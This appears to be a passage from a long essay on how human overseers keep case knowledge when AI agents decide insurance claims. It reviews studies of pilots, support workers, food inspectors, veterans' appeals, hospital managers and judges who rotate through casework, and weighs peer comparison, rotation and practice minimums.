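The same defence is harder to make for policy-setters. A doctor needs her unaided skill mainly when the AI is off, which may be rare, but the six need their knowledge of claims every time they revise the policy, even when every agent is working perfectly.

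### Recent practice among pilots

If practice maintains skill, people who have practised recently should do better than people who practised a great deal long ago. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested this by having 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

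In the claims office, this would favour a colleague who decides fifty claims a month over a veteran who decided 108,000 and then stopped five years ago. But a test at a single point in time can't show that recent practice caused the better flying. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do it more often and also be better at it. Total experience may also look unimportant only because every airline pilot has a lot of it. If so, the finding is little help in judging the value of someone's first few thousand hours, or claims.

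Haslbeck and Hoermann tested hand control, which Casner and colleagues found pilots keep better than the mental side of flying. If even hand control depends on recent practice, the mental side may depend on it more, but this test doesn't establish that.

### Support agents who kept what the AI taught them

The best evidence against a general decline comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers at a firm that introduced a generative AI assistant, which suggested replies while the workers talked to customers. Tsipursky (2026) recounts in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and that newer and less skilled workers gained most.

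The AI assistant sometimes stopped working, so the researchers could see how the agents managed without it. The agents kept some of their gains, and the less experienced ones had begun to communicate more like the firm's stronger performers. If they had simply relied on the AI without learning from it, their performance should have fallen to its old level or below as soon as the suggestions stopped.

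This evidence came from real work in a large workforce, and the agents didn't choose when the outages happened, but it covers only one firm and one kind of job. Tsipursky adds that outages provide more tentative evidence of what people retain than a long-term randomised test would. The gains that lasted were in productivity. Research on unused skills found that people can keep their speed while their accuracy falls, so an agent who closes chats quickly during an outage may not be giving good answers.

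Tsipursky tentatively suggests that the agents learned because they stayed involved. An agent reads a suggestion, changes it, sends it and sees how the customer reacts. A student who copies a complete solution does none of this, which may be why students with unrestricted use of a chatbot did worse on a later exam. He notes that nobody has tested this explanation directly.

If he is right, the study supports AI help where a person still decides each case much more than it supports handing the cases over. The six policy-setters get no suggestions they could adapt, and they don't see how claimants react. But the finding offers some hope for their successor from the data team, who has never decided a claim. She might learn faster by deciding real claims with an AI agent's suggestions than by reading old files. The support agents in the study picked up the habits of good colleagues this way,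 but she would pick up the AI agents' bad habits just as easily, including their reading of "gradual". Somebody who already knew claims would have to tell her which suggestions to distrust.

### How an accounting firm stopped noticing

Unlike most measurements of performance, case studies can explain how a skill disappeared, because researchers interview the people involved and reconstruct what happened. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 paper in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

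In a later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what caused such a loss at an accounting firm. The software worked well, so staff came to rely on it, which made both them and their managers complacent. The staff then paid less attention to what the software was doing, checked its results less carefully and did less to maintain their own competence. Their skill declined, but neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed, because the work still got done. The staff kept relying on the software and became less and less able to work without it.

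The same circle could arise in the claims office. Suppose the agents make a bad decision on one claim in 100, and a policy-setter reads 20 files a week. She will see about ten bad decisions a year. Most weeks she finds none, so she cuts her reading to five files a week and sees between two and three a year. If she has also lost half of her ability to recognise a bad decision, she notices about one. Judged by the number of bad decisions in her records, the agents would appear eight times more reliable, even though they had not changed. A manager who saw those records might reasonably question whether she needed to read files at all.

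A case study like this can show that the circle is possible and how its parts fit together, but not how common it is, since the researchers chose a firm where skill had already eroded. Accountants also have an advantage over policy-setters because much of their work has a right answer, and a wrong total will eventually fail to match another total. An insurer's accounts can be consistent even if one of its rules wrongly refuses claims for slow leaks.

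### Staff who met the cases but did not decide them

*Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making* (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020) describes a large German bank where an AI system took over loan decisions that advisers had once made themselves. Unlike the accountants, who lost the work itself, the advisers kept their customers and lost only the decision. They could not overrule the system or see how it had reached its answer.

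The bank is a useful comparison with the claims office, where the six no longer meet claimants or decide claims. A bank adviser still knows who is applying and why they want the money, but she no longer has to decide which facts matter and can't learn this from the system. Her case gives some reason to doubt that the office could maintain the six's case knowledge by sending them to visit claimants while the agents make the decisions. However, interviews with advisers can't measure how much worse they would be at judging a loan, and advisers who have lost status may also have reasons to stress their other losses.

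In the Windrush scandal, policy itself caused the harm, and automation had little to do with it. Before 1973, thousands of people had moved to Britain from Commonwealth countries, many of them in the Caribbean. They had a right to stay but often no document to prove it. As successive governments required employers, landlords and hospitals to check people's immigration status, some of them lost jobs, homes and medical treatment. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, detained others or removed them from the country. In the *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020), the inspector Wendy Williams concluded that the harm had been foreseeable and avoidable, and criticised the department for ignorance and thoughtlessness about race and these people's history.

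The review is evidence that officials did not know that many of the lawful residents their rules would affect had never needed papers. It does not prove that officials write bad policy when they are remote from cases. Much of what they didn't know was history and law, which they could have learned without deciding cases. Throughout this time, caseworkers were deciding cases and asking applicants for documents from decades earlier. Many applicants could not produce them, but for years this did not lead the department to change its rules.

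For the claims office, this suggests that keeping a few people on casework isn't enough if what they learn never reaches the six, or if they apply the policy as mechanically as an agent would. It also suggests that relying on complaints is risky. Someone who fears deportation has good reason not to write to the department that might deport her, so the people with the strongest grounds for complaint may have been the least likely to complain.

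### What workers say about themselves

Surveys are easy to conduct but hard to interpret. Scientific American reports that in a survey of American health workers, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Only a quarter of the endoscopists surveyed in the veterans' hospitals worried about relying on it too much. But the two groups answered different questions, and the endoscopists were describing a tool that most of them already used and liked. People who worry about AI in general may be partly worried about their jobs.

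Anthropic's 2025 survey of its own engineers is more informative because they had already begun to delegate the work they described. But the engineers who feared the "paradox of supervision" had kept far more of their work than the six have. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it, and some occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay sharp. The six might lose more and notice it less, since an engineer finds out she is rusty when she tries to fix something by hand, and the six have no similar occasion to find out.

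The engineers' worry about beginners has some experimental support. In the small trial by Shen and Tamkin, which Anthropic also ran, programmers who used AI to learn a new library scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while those who learned without it scored 67 per cent. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. Supervising an AI programmer consists largely of finding its errors, so newcomers who learn this way may lack the part of the skill they will need most.

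People can also overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. The fall in Poland surprised the researchers, several of whom work at the centres they studied, and the accounting firm's staff and managers could lose skill without knowing it. Self-reports are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for a loss than for measuring its size.

The closest comparison comes from research on managers, who, like policy-setters, direct work without doing it. In 2026 Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and colleagues introduced the idea of "epistemic de-skilling". The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* describes how managers who outsource their thinking to generative AI gradually lose knowledge and become less able to learn from experience. HR Dive (2026) reports that the researchers think this is more likely among managers who are very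 short of time and use AI as a shortcut.

This resembles the self-erosion claim, but the managers lose something different. They stop thinking through problems they still receive, whereas the six may think hard about a policy but lack cases to draw on. A policy-setter who wrote all the rules herself would avoid Lindebaum's problem and could still know nothing about this year's leaks. HR Dive also gives no sample of managers and no measurement of what they lost, so the account is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding about workplaces.

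Lindebaum and colleagues suggest that managers could instead use AI to challenge their assumptions and explore other scenarios. The six could ask an AI system to argue for the other reading of "sudden", but only after something had made them doubt that word.

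## Field trials of case review and managers' visits

A colleague who reads the word differently could raise that doubt. Food inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, usually visited restaurants alone and seldom learned whether a colleague would have written the same report. Daniel Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) describes a trial that randomly assigned half of them to spend one day a week for 16 weeks visiting premises with a randomly chosen colleague, in areas neither normally covered. They took turns leading the visits, but each scored the kitchen separately before they compared results. The other half of the staff worked as usual.

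The two inspectors in each pair disagreed in about 60 per cent of visits, although they had just seen the same kitchen. If the health code has one right answer for each item, at least one of the two reports was wrong whenever they disagreed. Every 100 visits therefore produced at least 60 wrong reports out of 200, or 30 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because inspectors who agree may both be wrong.

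Accounts differ on what the inspectors disagreed about. *Two heads are better than one*, a 2016 post on the county's blog, Public Health Insider, says they generally agreed about the risks but recorded violations differently. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the inspectors and helped lead the trial, wrote in a 2016 article republished by Stanford Law School that inspectors also differed over how large the risks were. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched staff make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and couldn't agree whether it was a violation.

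### How a disagreement became guidance

The inspectors in the trial met every week to discuss what they had found on the joint visits. Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that the county then wrote standards for common violations that inspectors scored inconsistently, and trained staff to use them.

Elias (2017), in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, recreated one of these meetings for a conference of food officials, using a real item from the code. Restaurants normally have to keep risky food at or below 41°F (5°C) or at or above 135°F (57°C). An exception called "time as a public health control" lets them leave food at other temperatures for up to four hours. In the exercise, inspectors had to identify the key point of each part of the rule and how much discretion, if any, they had over it. Her answer divides the exception into five requirements.

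| Requirement | The inspector's discretion |
|---|---|
| The food is a working supply, or ready to eat and for immediate consumption | None |
| The kitchen has written procedures | Some, over how detailed they must be |
| The food starts at 41°F or 135°F | None over the requirement, some over how to check it |
| Staff mark the food | None over the requirement, some over how they mark it |
| Staff serve the food or throw it away within four hours | None |

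Inspectors then tried the guidance on invented cases. In one, a kitchen marks its cooked meat with a discard time and says it throws away leftovers, but can't find its written procedures. If this is the first time inspectors have found the kitchen using the exception, it can pass, with a note to have the procedures ready by the next visit. In another, a school cafeteria puts tinned beans from a room-temperature cupboard on an unrefrigerated salad bar for an hour-long lunch, then throws away whatever remains. It fails because the beans did not start at the right temperature.

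The slides show what the county did when inspectors disagreed, though they don't connect this item to a particular disagreement. The county replaced one broad question (did the restaurant use the exception properly?) with five narrower ones, and settled where inspectors could use their own judgement. The six policy-setters could treat "gradual" in the same way. If two of them disagreed about the kitchen floor, they could ask separately how the joint failed, how long the water ran and whether anyone could have noticed it. They might let the agents decide what counts as proof that the owner was away, but not whether her absence matters.

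The bean case also shows a limit of the method. An hour on a salad bar probably isn't very dangerous, yet under the guidance every inspector must fail the cafeteria. Those at the meeting could settle what the code required without asking whether the requirement made sense. County inspectors have to work within a state code, but the six can rewrite theirs, so they could use a disagreement to improve the rule itself. A trial of inspectors applying somebody else's code can't show whether the six would do that well.

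### What the inspectors did afterwards

The trial also compared more than 28,000 solo inspections by staff in the two groups. The paired visits and meetings raised the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17 to 19 per cent. Most of the rise came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the group became more consistent.

Nobody independently recorded what was wrong in each kitchen, so the increase in citations doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate. The reluctant inspectors may have learned to see problems they used to miss, or they may have seen them all along and dealt with them by talking to the cook, as the owner of one restaurant chain suspected. The county's claim that its staff already agreed about risks favours the second explanation. If that is right, the trial changed how people recorded their decisions more than it improved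 their ability to make them.

Some inspectors did pick up case knowledge. Three mentioned Ray Solis, a colleague with 18 years in the job, who asked delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart. A slicer that looks clean can be filthy inside, and one such machine had contributed to a salmonella outbreak the year before. The three learned this by going out with Solis. They might never have found it in a file, because an inspector who doesn't ask to see inside a slicer can't record what is there.

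The trial tested the joint visits, the meetings and the new guidance as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The package took fairly little time, though. Elias estimated that making peer review permanent would raise each inspector's time for training and quality checks from 145 to 189 hours a year, or from 7 to 9 per cent of working time. One of the six could decide about 260 claims in the extra 44 hours.

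King County extended peer review to all its food inspectors, but Ho and Elias say substantial differences between inspectors remained. In January 2017 the county also began to give restaurants public ratings based on their inspections. Inspectors then cited fewer critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness. Yet independent contractors who observed kitchens without reporting to the owners saw no appreciable change in risky practices. The inspectors had apparently become more lenient once their scores affected a restaurant's public rating. If a claims office used its policy-setters' decisions to rate its AI agents, or the managers who bought them, the policy-setters might become more lenient in the same way.

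### Checking drafts at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, the people who looked for errors also produced the score. The board decides around 100,000 appeals a year, many from veterans whose claims for disability benefits have failed. Its judges sign the decisions, but for years a team of staff attorneys first read a random 5 to 10 per cent of the drafts. If they found a legal error, they sent a memo to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

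Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the random selection of drafts to test whether the attorneys' review helped. It had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed the reviewed decisions to the next court, or on how often that court reversed them or sent them back. Comparing drafts that the attorneys read with drafts they didn't could miss some benefits, since a judge who learned from a memo might write all her later decisions better, reviewed or not.

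The study argues that the design probably caused the failure. The accuracy rate that the Board reported as a measure of its performance also came from the reviewers' findings. Every error they recorded lowered the rate, so the Board's reported performance improved if it counted fewer things as errors.

Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later examined how the review worked. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress that the attorneys looked only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. Most of the team, including its chief, had to agree on an error before they could tell a judge about it. In fiscal year 2022 they found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled from the Board's newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. Meanwhile, the court was sending back about 80 per cent of the Board decisions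 that veterans appealed.

The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because veterans appeal only a small share of decisions. Suppose they appeal 8,000 decisions out of 100,000 and the court sends back 6,400. If 8.1 per cent of all decisions contain an error, 8,100 do. The court and the reviewers could both be counting the same errors correctly if veterans appealed 6,400 of the 8,100 faulty decisions and only 1,600 of the 91,900 sound ones. Veterans are unlikely to pick out faulty decisions that accurately, so the court and the reviewers were probably counting different things. About three quarters of the court's recorded reasons for sending cases back were that the Board had not explained its decision adequately, and people can nearly always debate whether an explanation is adequate.

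The Board reasonably pointed out that most of these cases go back because the two sides agree to it, usually without a judge's ruling, and that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year. A case that goes back may still end with the same answer. But court officials told the GAO that these agreements generally involve an admission that the department made an error or needs more information.

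Counting only undebatable errors would be particularly unhelpful in the claims office, because hard cases are debatable almost by definition. A reviewer might have decided the kitchen floor claim differently herself, but she couldn't call a refusal that follows the policy an undebatable mistake. The office could check thousands of refusals this way, report excellent accuracy and never send the six a case that might change their minds about a rule.

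Curda also found that the Board did little with the errors its attorneys did identify. Judges could ignore the memos, and the Board didn't check whether the judges had corrected the errors. One official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked it, and the Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years the GAO examined. The attorneys circulated a monthly digest of errors and ran training, but the Board hadn't systematically studied what caused the errors or whether the training reduced them. Officials didn't know why mistakes about the Board's jurisdiction had fallen from about 20 per cent of all errors to 4 per cent in a year.

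They had a theory about the most common error, which was sending cases back to the benefits office unnecessarily. Congress had changed the appeals system, and some judges may have been applying its old rules because they thought this would help the veteran. If so, the judges' knowledge was out of date even though they decided cases all the time. Casework exposes people to new kinds of case, but it may not correct a mistaken belief about the rules if nobody tells them that their decisions were wrong.

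The Social Security Administration, which also decides disability claims, used "heat maps" to see whether an error was common among its judges or limited to one. An error that only one judge makes suggests that the judge needs help, while one that most judges make may point to an unclear rule. The GAO recommended that the Board also study consistency among its judges, but the Board objected that this might threaten their independence.

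An insurer has no such reason to avoid comparing its AI agents. But King County found its unclear code items because people read them differently. Agents that all run on one model may all read "gradual" the same way, which would make a vague word look clear.

### Managers who came to watch

Senior managers can also try to learn about the work by going to see it. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested this in American hospitals. From a random sample of 92 hospitals, they randomly chose 24 to run a programme of visits for 18 months from January 2005, and 20 completed it. Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nursing officer, each spent between half an hour and two hours in the same part of the hospital, each watching a different person or process. They could also hold an open meeting with staff about safety. Afterwards,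 the managers met to list the problems and decide what to do about them.

Tucker and Singer asked nurses before and after the programme to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with four statements about whether quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 work areas that had the programme, and stayed at about 3.8 in 138 similar areas elsewhere. The 0.09-point fall could have been chance. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size and a low starting score, areas with the programme did 0.17 points worse than the others, which was statistically significant.

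The visits appear to have lowered nurses' opinion of how well their hospital was improving, but that doesn't mean they harmed patients. The hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents, and clinical data that became public later showed no significant relationship with the programme. Nurses may also have become more aware of problems because the managers had asked about them. One hospital's safety officer said that raising awareness of a problem without resolving it becomes "a bone of contention". On average, staff and managers identified 19 problems in each area and acted on 11.

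Nurses' scores improved more where easy problems made up a larger share of those the hospital solved. They also improved more where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of the problems. Solving the problems staff had ranked most serious made no detectable difference. In one emergency department, a manager spent a whole meeting on the ranking, and the department then solved none of the problems on its list.

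The paper probably exaggerates the size of these associations. It reports that an increase of 27 percentage points in the share of easy problems, which is one standard deviation, went with a gain of a full point. But its coefficient of 1.00 seems to describe a move from no easy problems to nothing but easy problems. On that reading, the gain would be

1.00 × 0.27 = 0.27 points

With the same correction, the gain from managers taking responsibility falls from 0.79 points to about 0.18. The hospitals also chose how to run their programmes, so good management may explain both why some wards solved more problems and why their nurses were happier. The result for easy problems comes from only 24 work areas in eight hospitals.

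The trial didn't measure what the managers learned, though some clearly learned something. At one hospital, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare drugs at once. The chief operating officer said this had seemed a little thing until one watched the nurses at work, and the hospital moved the drugs to a larger room. But each area received an average of only 3.4 visits over 18 months. Even at two hours a visit, that is less than seven hours of watching, often divided among several people. A policy-setter who spent seven hours beside a claims handler would probably notice a few obvious obstacles but not learn to decide a claim.

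### Deciding, checking and watching

In all three trials, people went back to individual cases or to the place where the work happened, but with very different results.

| | King County | Veterans' appeals | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Decided the same case separately, then compared | Checked another person's draft | Watched the work and asked about it |
| What they looked for | Any difference between two answers | Undebatable errors | Obstacles and dangers |
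| What followed | Guidance and training on disputed items | Memos that judges could ignore, and general training | Action on some of the problems |
| Outcome measured | Violations cited in later solo inspections | Appeals, reversals and cases sent back | Nurses' opinion of improvement |
| Effect | Up 17 to 19% | None appreciable | Down 0.17 points |

One explanation is that deciding a case reveals more than checking or watching does. An inspector had to decide every item before she knew her colleague's answer, so the two found differences that neither had been looking for. Somebody who reads a finished draft is more likely to ask whether it is defensible, and a competent draft usually is. A manager who watches a nurse doesn't have to reach an answer. If this explanation is right, the six would learn more from deciding claims in parallel, without seeing the agents' answers, than from reading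 the same number of refusals.

But this is an inference from three different settings, and the trials fit another explanation about equally well, which is that a method's success may depend only on whether somebody acts on the findings. King County turned its findings into new guidance, whereas the Board sent memos without checking whether anyone acted on them. In the hospital trial, areas did better where managers took responsibility for getting problems solved. This gives the second explanation some direct support, though not from random assignment. By contrast, no trial varied whether people decided a case or only checked it.

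The choice of outcome may also explain some of the contrast. King County's training was about when to cite a violation, and the trial then counted citations. The study of veterans' appeals measured what a separate court did, often much later and for its own reasons. If Ho had measured food poisoning, he might have found no effect either. The participants also differed. Inspectors compared notes with peers who did the same job, and Solis's colleagues could learn from watching him because they already knew how to inspect a delicatessen. A hospital executive may not know enough about nursing to recognise a good habit.

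An insurer with many offices could test the two explanations together. It could randomly choose which policy-setters decide claims before seeing the agents' answers and which read those answers first. Within each group, it could randomly choose which offices must revise a rule whenever a disagreement shows that it has two plausible readings. The insurer would also need to test the revised rules on new claims. None of the three trials measured the quality of the rules policy-setters wrote, so even the King County result is only indirect evidence that comparing decisions would improve a policy.

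All three trials also involved human deciders, who can change their habits after a conversation. In King County, the measured gain came largely from reluctant inspectors who began to cite more violations. In the claims office, an argument between two policy-setters about a kitchen floor won't change how the AI agents apply "gradual" until someone revises the policy or the agents' instructions. The revision then affects every similar claim at once, so good and bad changes both spread much faster than they could among inspectors.

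## Rotation through casework and minimum practice rules

King County's inspectors could compare answers because they all still inspected kitchens. Once AI agents decide every claim, the six policy-setters have no casework to compare unless their office arranges some. It could rotate them back to claims for set periods, or adopt a *practice minimum*, a rule that people must do a stated amount of the work to keep their role. American courts have tried rotation, and American regulators impose practice minimums on reactor operators and airline pilots. Hardly anyone has compared people who went back to casework with similar people who didn't, so there is more evidence about the burdens of these arrangements and how they lapse than about how much people learn from them.

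### Supreme Court justices on circuit

From 1789, justices of the US Supreme Court spent much of the year sitting on lower courts around the country, a duty known as riding circuit. Stras (2007) describes in *Why Supreme Court Justices Should Ride Circuit Again* how Congress created circuit courts, which held trials and heard some appeals, but gave them no judges of their own. Two justices and a local district judge held court twice a year in each district. The Supreme Court had no cases in its first two terms, when riding circuit was the justices' only duty.

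Congress probably made the justices ride circuit mainly because it was cheap, but defenders of the practice also valued what the justices learned. On circuit they applied the laws of different states, which they might later have to interpret in Washington, and they saw how litigation worked in practice. In 1848 Senator George Badger warned that justices who stayed in the capital would stop seeing the rules of evidence applied to real cases. He predicted they would become "philosophical and speculative" and eventually lose the ability to do their job.

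Badger's warning closely resembles the self-erosion claim, but it was a prediction made in a political debate. Other defenders of circuit riding had reasons to keep it whether or not it taught the justices anything. Some wanted citizens to see the justices in person, and others feared that a Court confined to Washington would favour federal power over the states.

Most of the justices hated riding circuit. Those on the southern circuit travelled nearly 2,000 miles a year over bad roads, often for six months or more, and paid for their own lodging. Two justices resigned over the travel in the first decade, and the justices once offered to give up part of their salaries if Congress would end it.

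Congress ended the justices' circuit duty in 1801, but a new majority restored it a year later. The duty then shrank gradually. By 1869 the law required a justice to visit each district only once every two years, and in the 1880s many justices neglected even that, because the Supreme Court had fallen years behind with its own cases. District judges often held the circuit courts alone and reviewed their own earlier rulings. In 1891 Congress created the modern courts of appeals and stopped requiring justices to sit in the lower courts. It abolished the old circuit courts in 1911.

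Rotation in the claims office could lapse in the same way, because a week of casework can nearly always be put off until next month to make room for work with a deadline, such as a budget review. The history can't show whether the Court's rules got worse once the justices stayed in Washington, because the 1891 law also began letting the Court choose its cases, and much else changed in the same years.

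### Plans to send the justices back

Stras argues the old objections no longer apply. Justices can now travel by plane, and they issued only 74 signed opinions in the 2003 term, compared with 298 in 1886. He also thinks the modern Court needs the experience more, because it takes few cases, announces broad rules in them, and may not return to a question for years. After a 1989 ruling on job discrimination, about 14 years passed before the Court settled what kind of evidence an employee needed. Stras quotes a dissent in which William Rehnquist compared the majority's opinion to "a treatise about cooking by someone who has never cooked before" because it announced a rule without applying it to the facts.

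Stras proposed that each Supreme Court justice spend five days a year, during the summer recess, hearing cases in a court of appeals. Calabresi and Presser (2006) had proposed that each justice serve four weeks a year as a trial judge. Stras objects that a modern trial judge spends much of her time managing cases before trial. Civil cases that went to trial in 2005 typically took about 22 months from filing to judgment, so a justice visiting for four weeks would see only fragments of them. Only one of the justices then on the Court had been a trial judge.

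The objection is a good one, but Stras's own plan gives up much of what Badger wanted. In a court of appeals, a justice would read a finished record and discuss it with other judges, much as she does already, and would never hear a witness. She would, however, have to apply the Supreme Court's rules to ordinary disputes she hadn't chosen. This is probably the part of the job a policy-setter most needs, and it is much easier to arrange in a claims office, where she could decide about 200 claims from start to finish in a week.

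Both plans had other aims. Calabresi and Presser hoped to discourage justices from borrowing European legal ideas and to encourage elderly ones to retire. Stras also cites studies in which judges with heavier workloads were more likely to retire. Compulsory casework might drive out policy-setters who dislike it, including some of the most experienced. Congress adopted neither plan. *Bilateral Judicial Reform* (Blackman, 2025) has proposed circuit riding again.

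### Appellate judges who try cases

Judges on the federal courts of appeals can already sit in trial courts, but few do. Marin Levy interviewed judges and senior court staff in five appellate circuits for *Visiting Judges: Riding Circuit and Beyond* (2023). She found that none had a custom of sending appellate judges to trial courts. Several judges thought time "in the trenches" would help them understand the pressures on trial judges, but several also said they would be reluctant to go because a higher court might reverse them.

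In the year to September 2021, federal trial courts received 215 visiting judges of all kinds, many of them presumably trial judges from elsewhere. Levy credits them with 1,713 of the 335,473 cases those courts closed, although the figures in her footnote add up to 2,327. Both totals are less than 1 per cent of the cases closed.

The visits can also be very short. The Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, lists its judges' visits in *Judges Sitting by Designation with Other Circuits* (2012). William Bryson sat in a Texas trial court for ten days that year, in three spells. An earlier list shows that his colleague Kimberly Moore spent one working week in another. An interview on the legal blog How Appealing suggests what such a visitor might learn. She has to rule on evidence instantly, without looking up the law, so she should get a more realistic sense of what a fair trial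 involves. But trials take up only a small part of a trial judge's time, and she would miss most of the other work.

There is very little evidence about how well these visitors perform. Rehnquist presided over a trial in Virginia in 1984, while a Supreme Court justice, and the appeals court later held that he should not have let the case go to trial. Stras says it is unclear whether unfamiliarity with the case contributed. One reversal is not enough to judge visitors in general, but it makes the other judges' reluctance easier to understand.

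*Prior District Court Service Boosts Appellate Judges’ Propensity to Affirm* (2026) examined 94,000 criminal appeals and found that appellate judges who had served in trial courts upheld the trial court more often. Former trial judges may recognise when a ruling was reasonable under pressure, or they may sympathise with people who do their old job.

Research on trial judges who visit appellate courts has the same problem. Lemley and Miller found that American trial judges were reversed less often after sitting on a patent appeal with the Federal Circuit, but warned that such visits were not as simple a remedy as they seemed. In Taiwan, trial judges serve temporarily in appellate courts. *Learning or Networking?* used a comparison group to show that reversals fell when the trial judge's former appellate colleagues heard the appeal. Better judging should have reduced reversals whoever heard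 the appeal, so at least part of the fall probably came from personal ties. A claims office that wanted to know whether rotation had improved its policy-setters' work should therefore have that work marked by people who don't know who did it.

### Two designs from child protection

Eileen Munro's review of child protection in England, which the government published in 2011, recommended that every local authority appoint a principal child and family social worker. This person would be a senior manager who was still active in frontline practice and could report the front line's experience to every level of management. Nobody would have to rotate between casework and management, because the same person would do both all year.

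Local authorities created the posts, and in 2013 the government appointed a national chief social worker for children and families, another of Munro's recommendations. But principal social workers have also taken on training, quality checks and support for staff, which compete with casework for their time. No comparison appears to show whether having principal social workers led authorities to write better procedures. The claims office could copy the post by having one of the six decide claims for half of each week, but this would help only if the other five listened to her. As the only one still deciding claims, she might find it hard to persuade colleagues who no longer know the work that the word "gradual" is a problem.

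*Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State* (2009), by Kathleen Noonan, Charles Sabel and William Simon, describes the Quality Service Review, which child welfare agencies in Alabama and Utah used during reforms that followed lawsuits. A pair of reviewers takes one case from a small sample and reads the file, then interviews the child where possible, the parents, the caseworker and others, such as teachers. They score how the child is doing and how well the agency has served the family. The reviewers then discuss their cases with colleagues, and recurring problems can lead to new training or a change of policy.

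At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, reviewers asked whether a draft contained an undebatable error. In a Quality Service Review, reviewers must form their own view of what a family needed, and they learn facts that aren't in the file. A policy-setter who reviewed the kitchen floor claim this way would call the owner to find out what had happened to the house since the refusal. But the reviewers don't decide the case, and a review of a few dozen cases is too small to estimate how common a rare problem is.

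Courts later ended their supervision of both agencies, and several other states adopted versions of the review. The reforms also brought extra money and staff, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from studying cases.

### Practice minimums for operators and pilots

A practice minimum applies whether or not a manager finds a convenient week. Gan and Gan describe two from American federal rules. To stay on active status, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must do 40 hours of the job under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot may serve on a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type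 in the preceding 90 days.

The choice of period affects how long someone can go without practice. Under a calendar-quarter rule, an operator could work all seven shifts in the first week of January and the next seven in the last week of June, leaving a gap of more than five months. The pilots' rule doesn't allow such a gap because it looks back 90 days from each flight. But the operators' rule requires 56 or 60 hours of the actual job, whereas a pilot could make three takeoffs and landings in a day or two. A pilot could also meet the landing requirement while always using the flight computer to navigate. Casner and colleagues found that pilots navigated badly without it.

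In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who relied on automation could still fly well by hand, and that it could not easily determine how often they flew manually.

A claims office could avoid that failure because its software would record every claim a policy-setter decided. But the record would look the same if she rushed through a hundred claims on the last afternoon of the quarter. Gan and Gan warn that requiring people to click does not ensure that they learn. The operators' annual test is a partial safeguard because it measures what they can do as well as their hours worked.

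None of this shows whether the minimums are set at the right level or how much difference they make. Every licensed operator is subject to the same rule, so there is no exempt group to compare them with. The finding that recent practice predicts better manual flying gives some support to requiring regular practice, but it doesn't show whether an operator needs seven shifts a quarter or three.

### What a minimum would cost the claims office

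If the office required each policy-setter to do 56 hours of casework a quarter, she would decide 336 claims in that time at ten minutes each, or 112 a month. The six together would decide 672 a month, about a third of 1 per cent of the total. Each would give up about an eighth of her working time, so the office would lose the equivalent of three quarters of one full-time policy-setter. That is far less than the early justices gave up, but the office would lose this time every quarter, and the benefit would be hard to show in any single quarter.

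But this is too little casework to teach anyone much about rare claims. At 112 claims a month, a policy-setter would see a one-in-10,000 type of claim about once every seven years. Reactor operators have the same problem with rare faults, which is presumably why their rules require separate practice on abnormal events.

The office could find more of the policy's bad results in the same hours if the six worked on one type of claim at a time. In the earlier example, the policy gave a bad result in 40 of the month's 4,000 water-damage claims. If the six drew their 672 claims at random from all 200,000, they would meet one such claim about every seven months. If they spent a month on water damage alone, they would meet six or seven. They would have to rotate through the types of claim because they can't know in advance which part of the policy is going wrong.

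People who rotate through casework may miss the significant cases if assignment is left to chance or politeness. In interviews for an earlier article, also called *Visiting Judges* (Levy, 2019), several judges said they couldn't expect visitors to write opinions in significant cases. A former chief judge in Washington recalled that visitors "didn't want to carry the big cases" because they lacked practice with them. *Designated Diffidence* (2024) found that in labour law cases, visiting trial judges wrote notably fewer majority opinions and dissents than the appellate judges they sat with.

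These visitors were mostly junior to their hosts. A senior visitor might insist on difficult cases, but her hosts might also give her tidy ones that she could finish before she left. In the claims office, a policy-setter who is out of practice and short of time also has reason to prefer a simple claim, such as a cracked windscreen, to a complicated one, such as a slow leak. Drawing her claims at random within each type would prevent this, provided she couldn't send any back.

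### When no casework post remains

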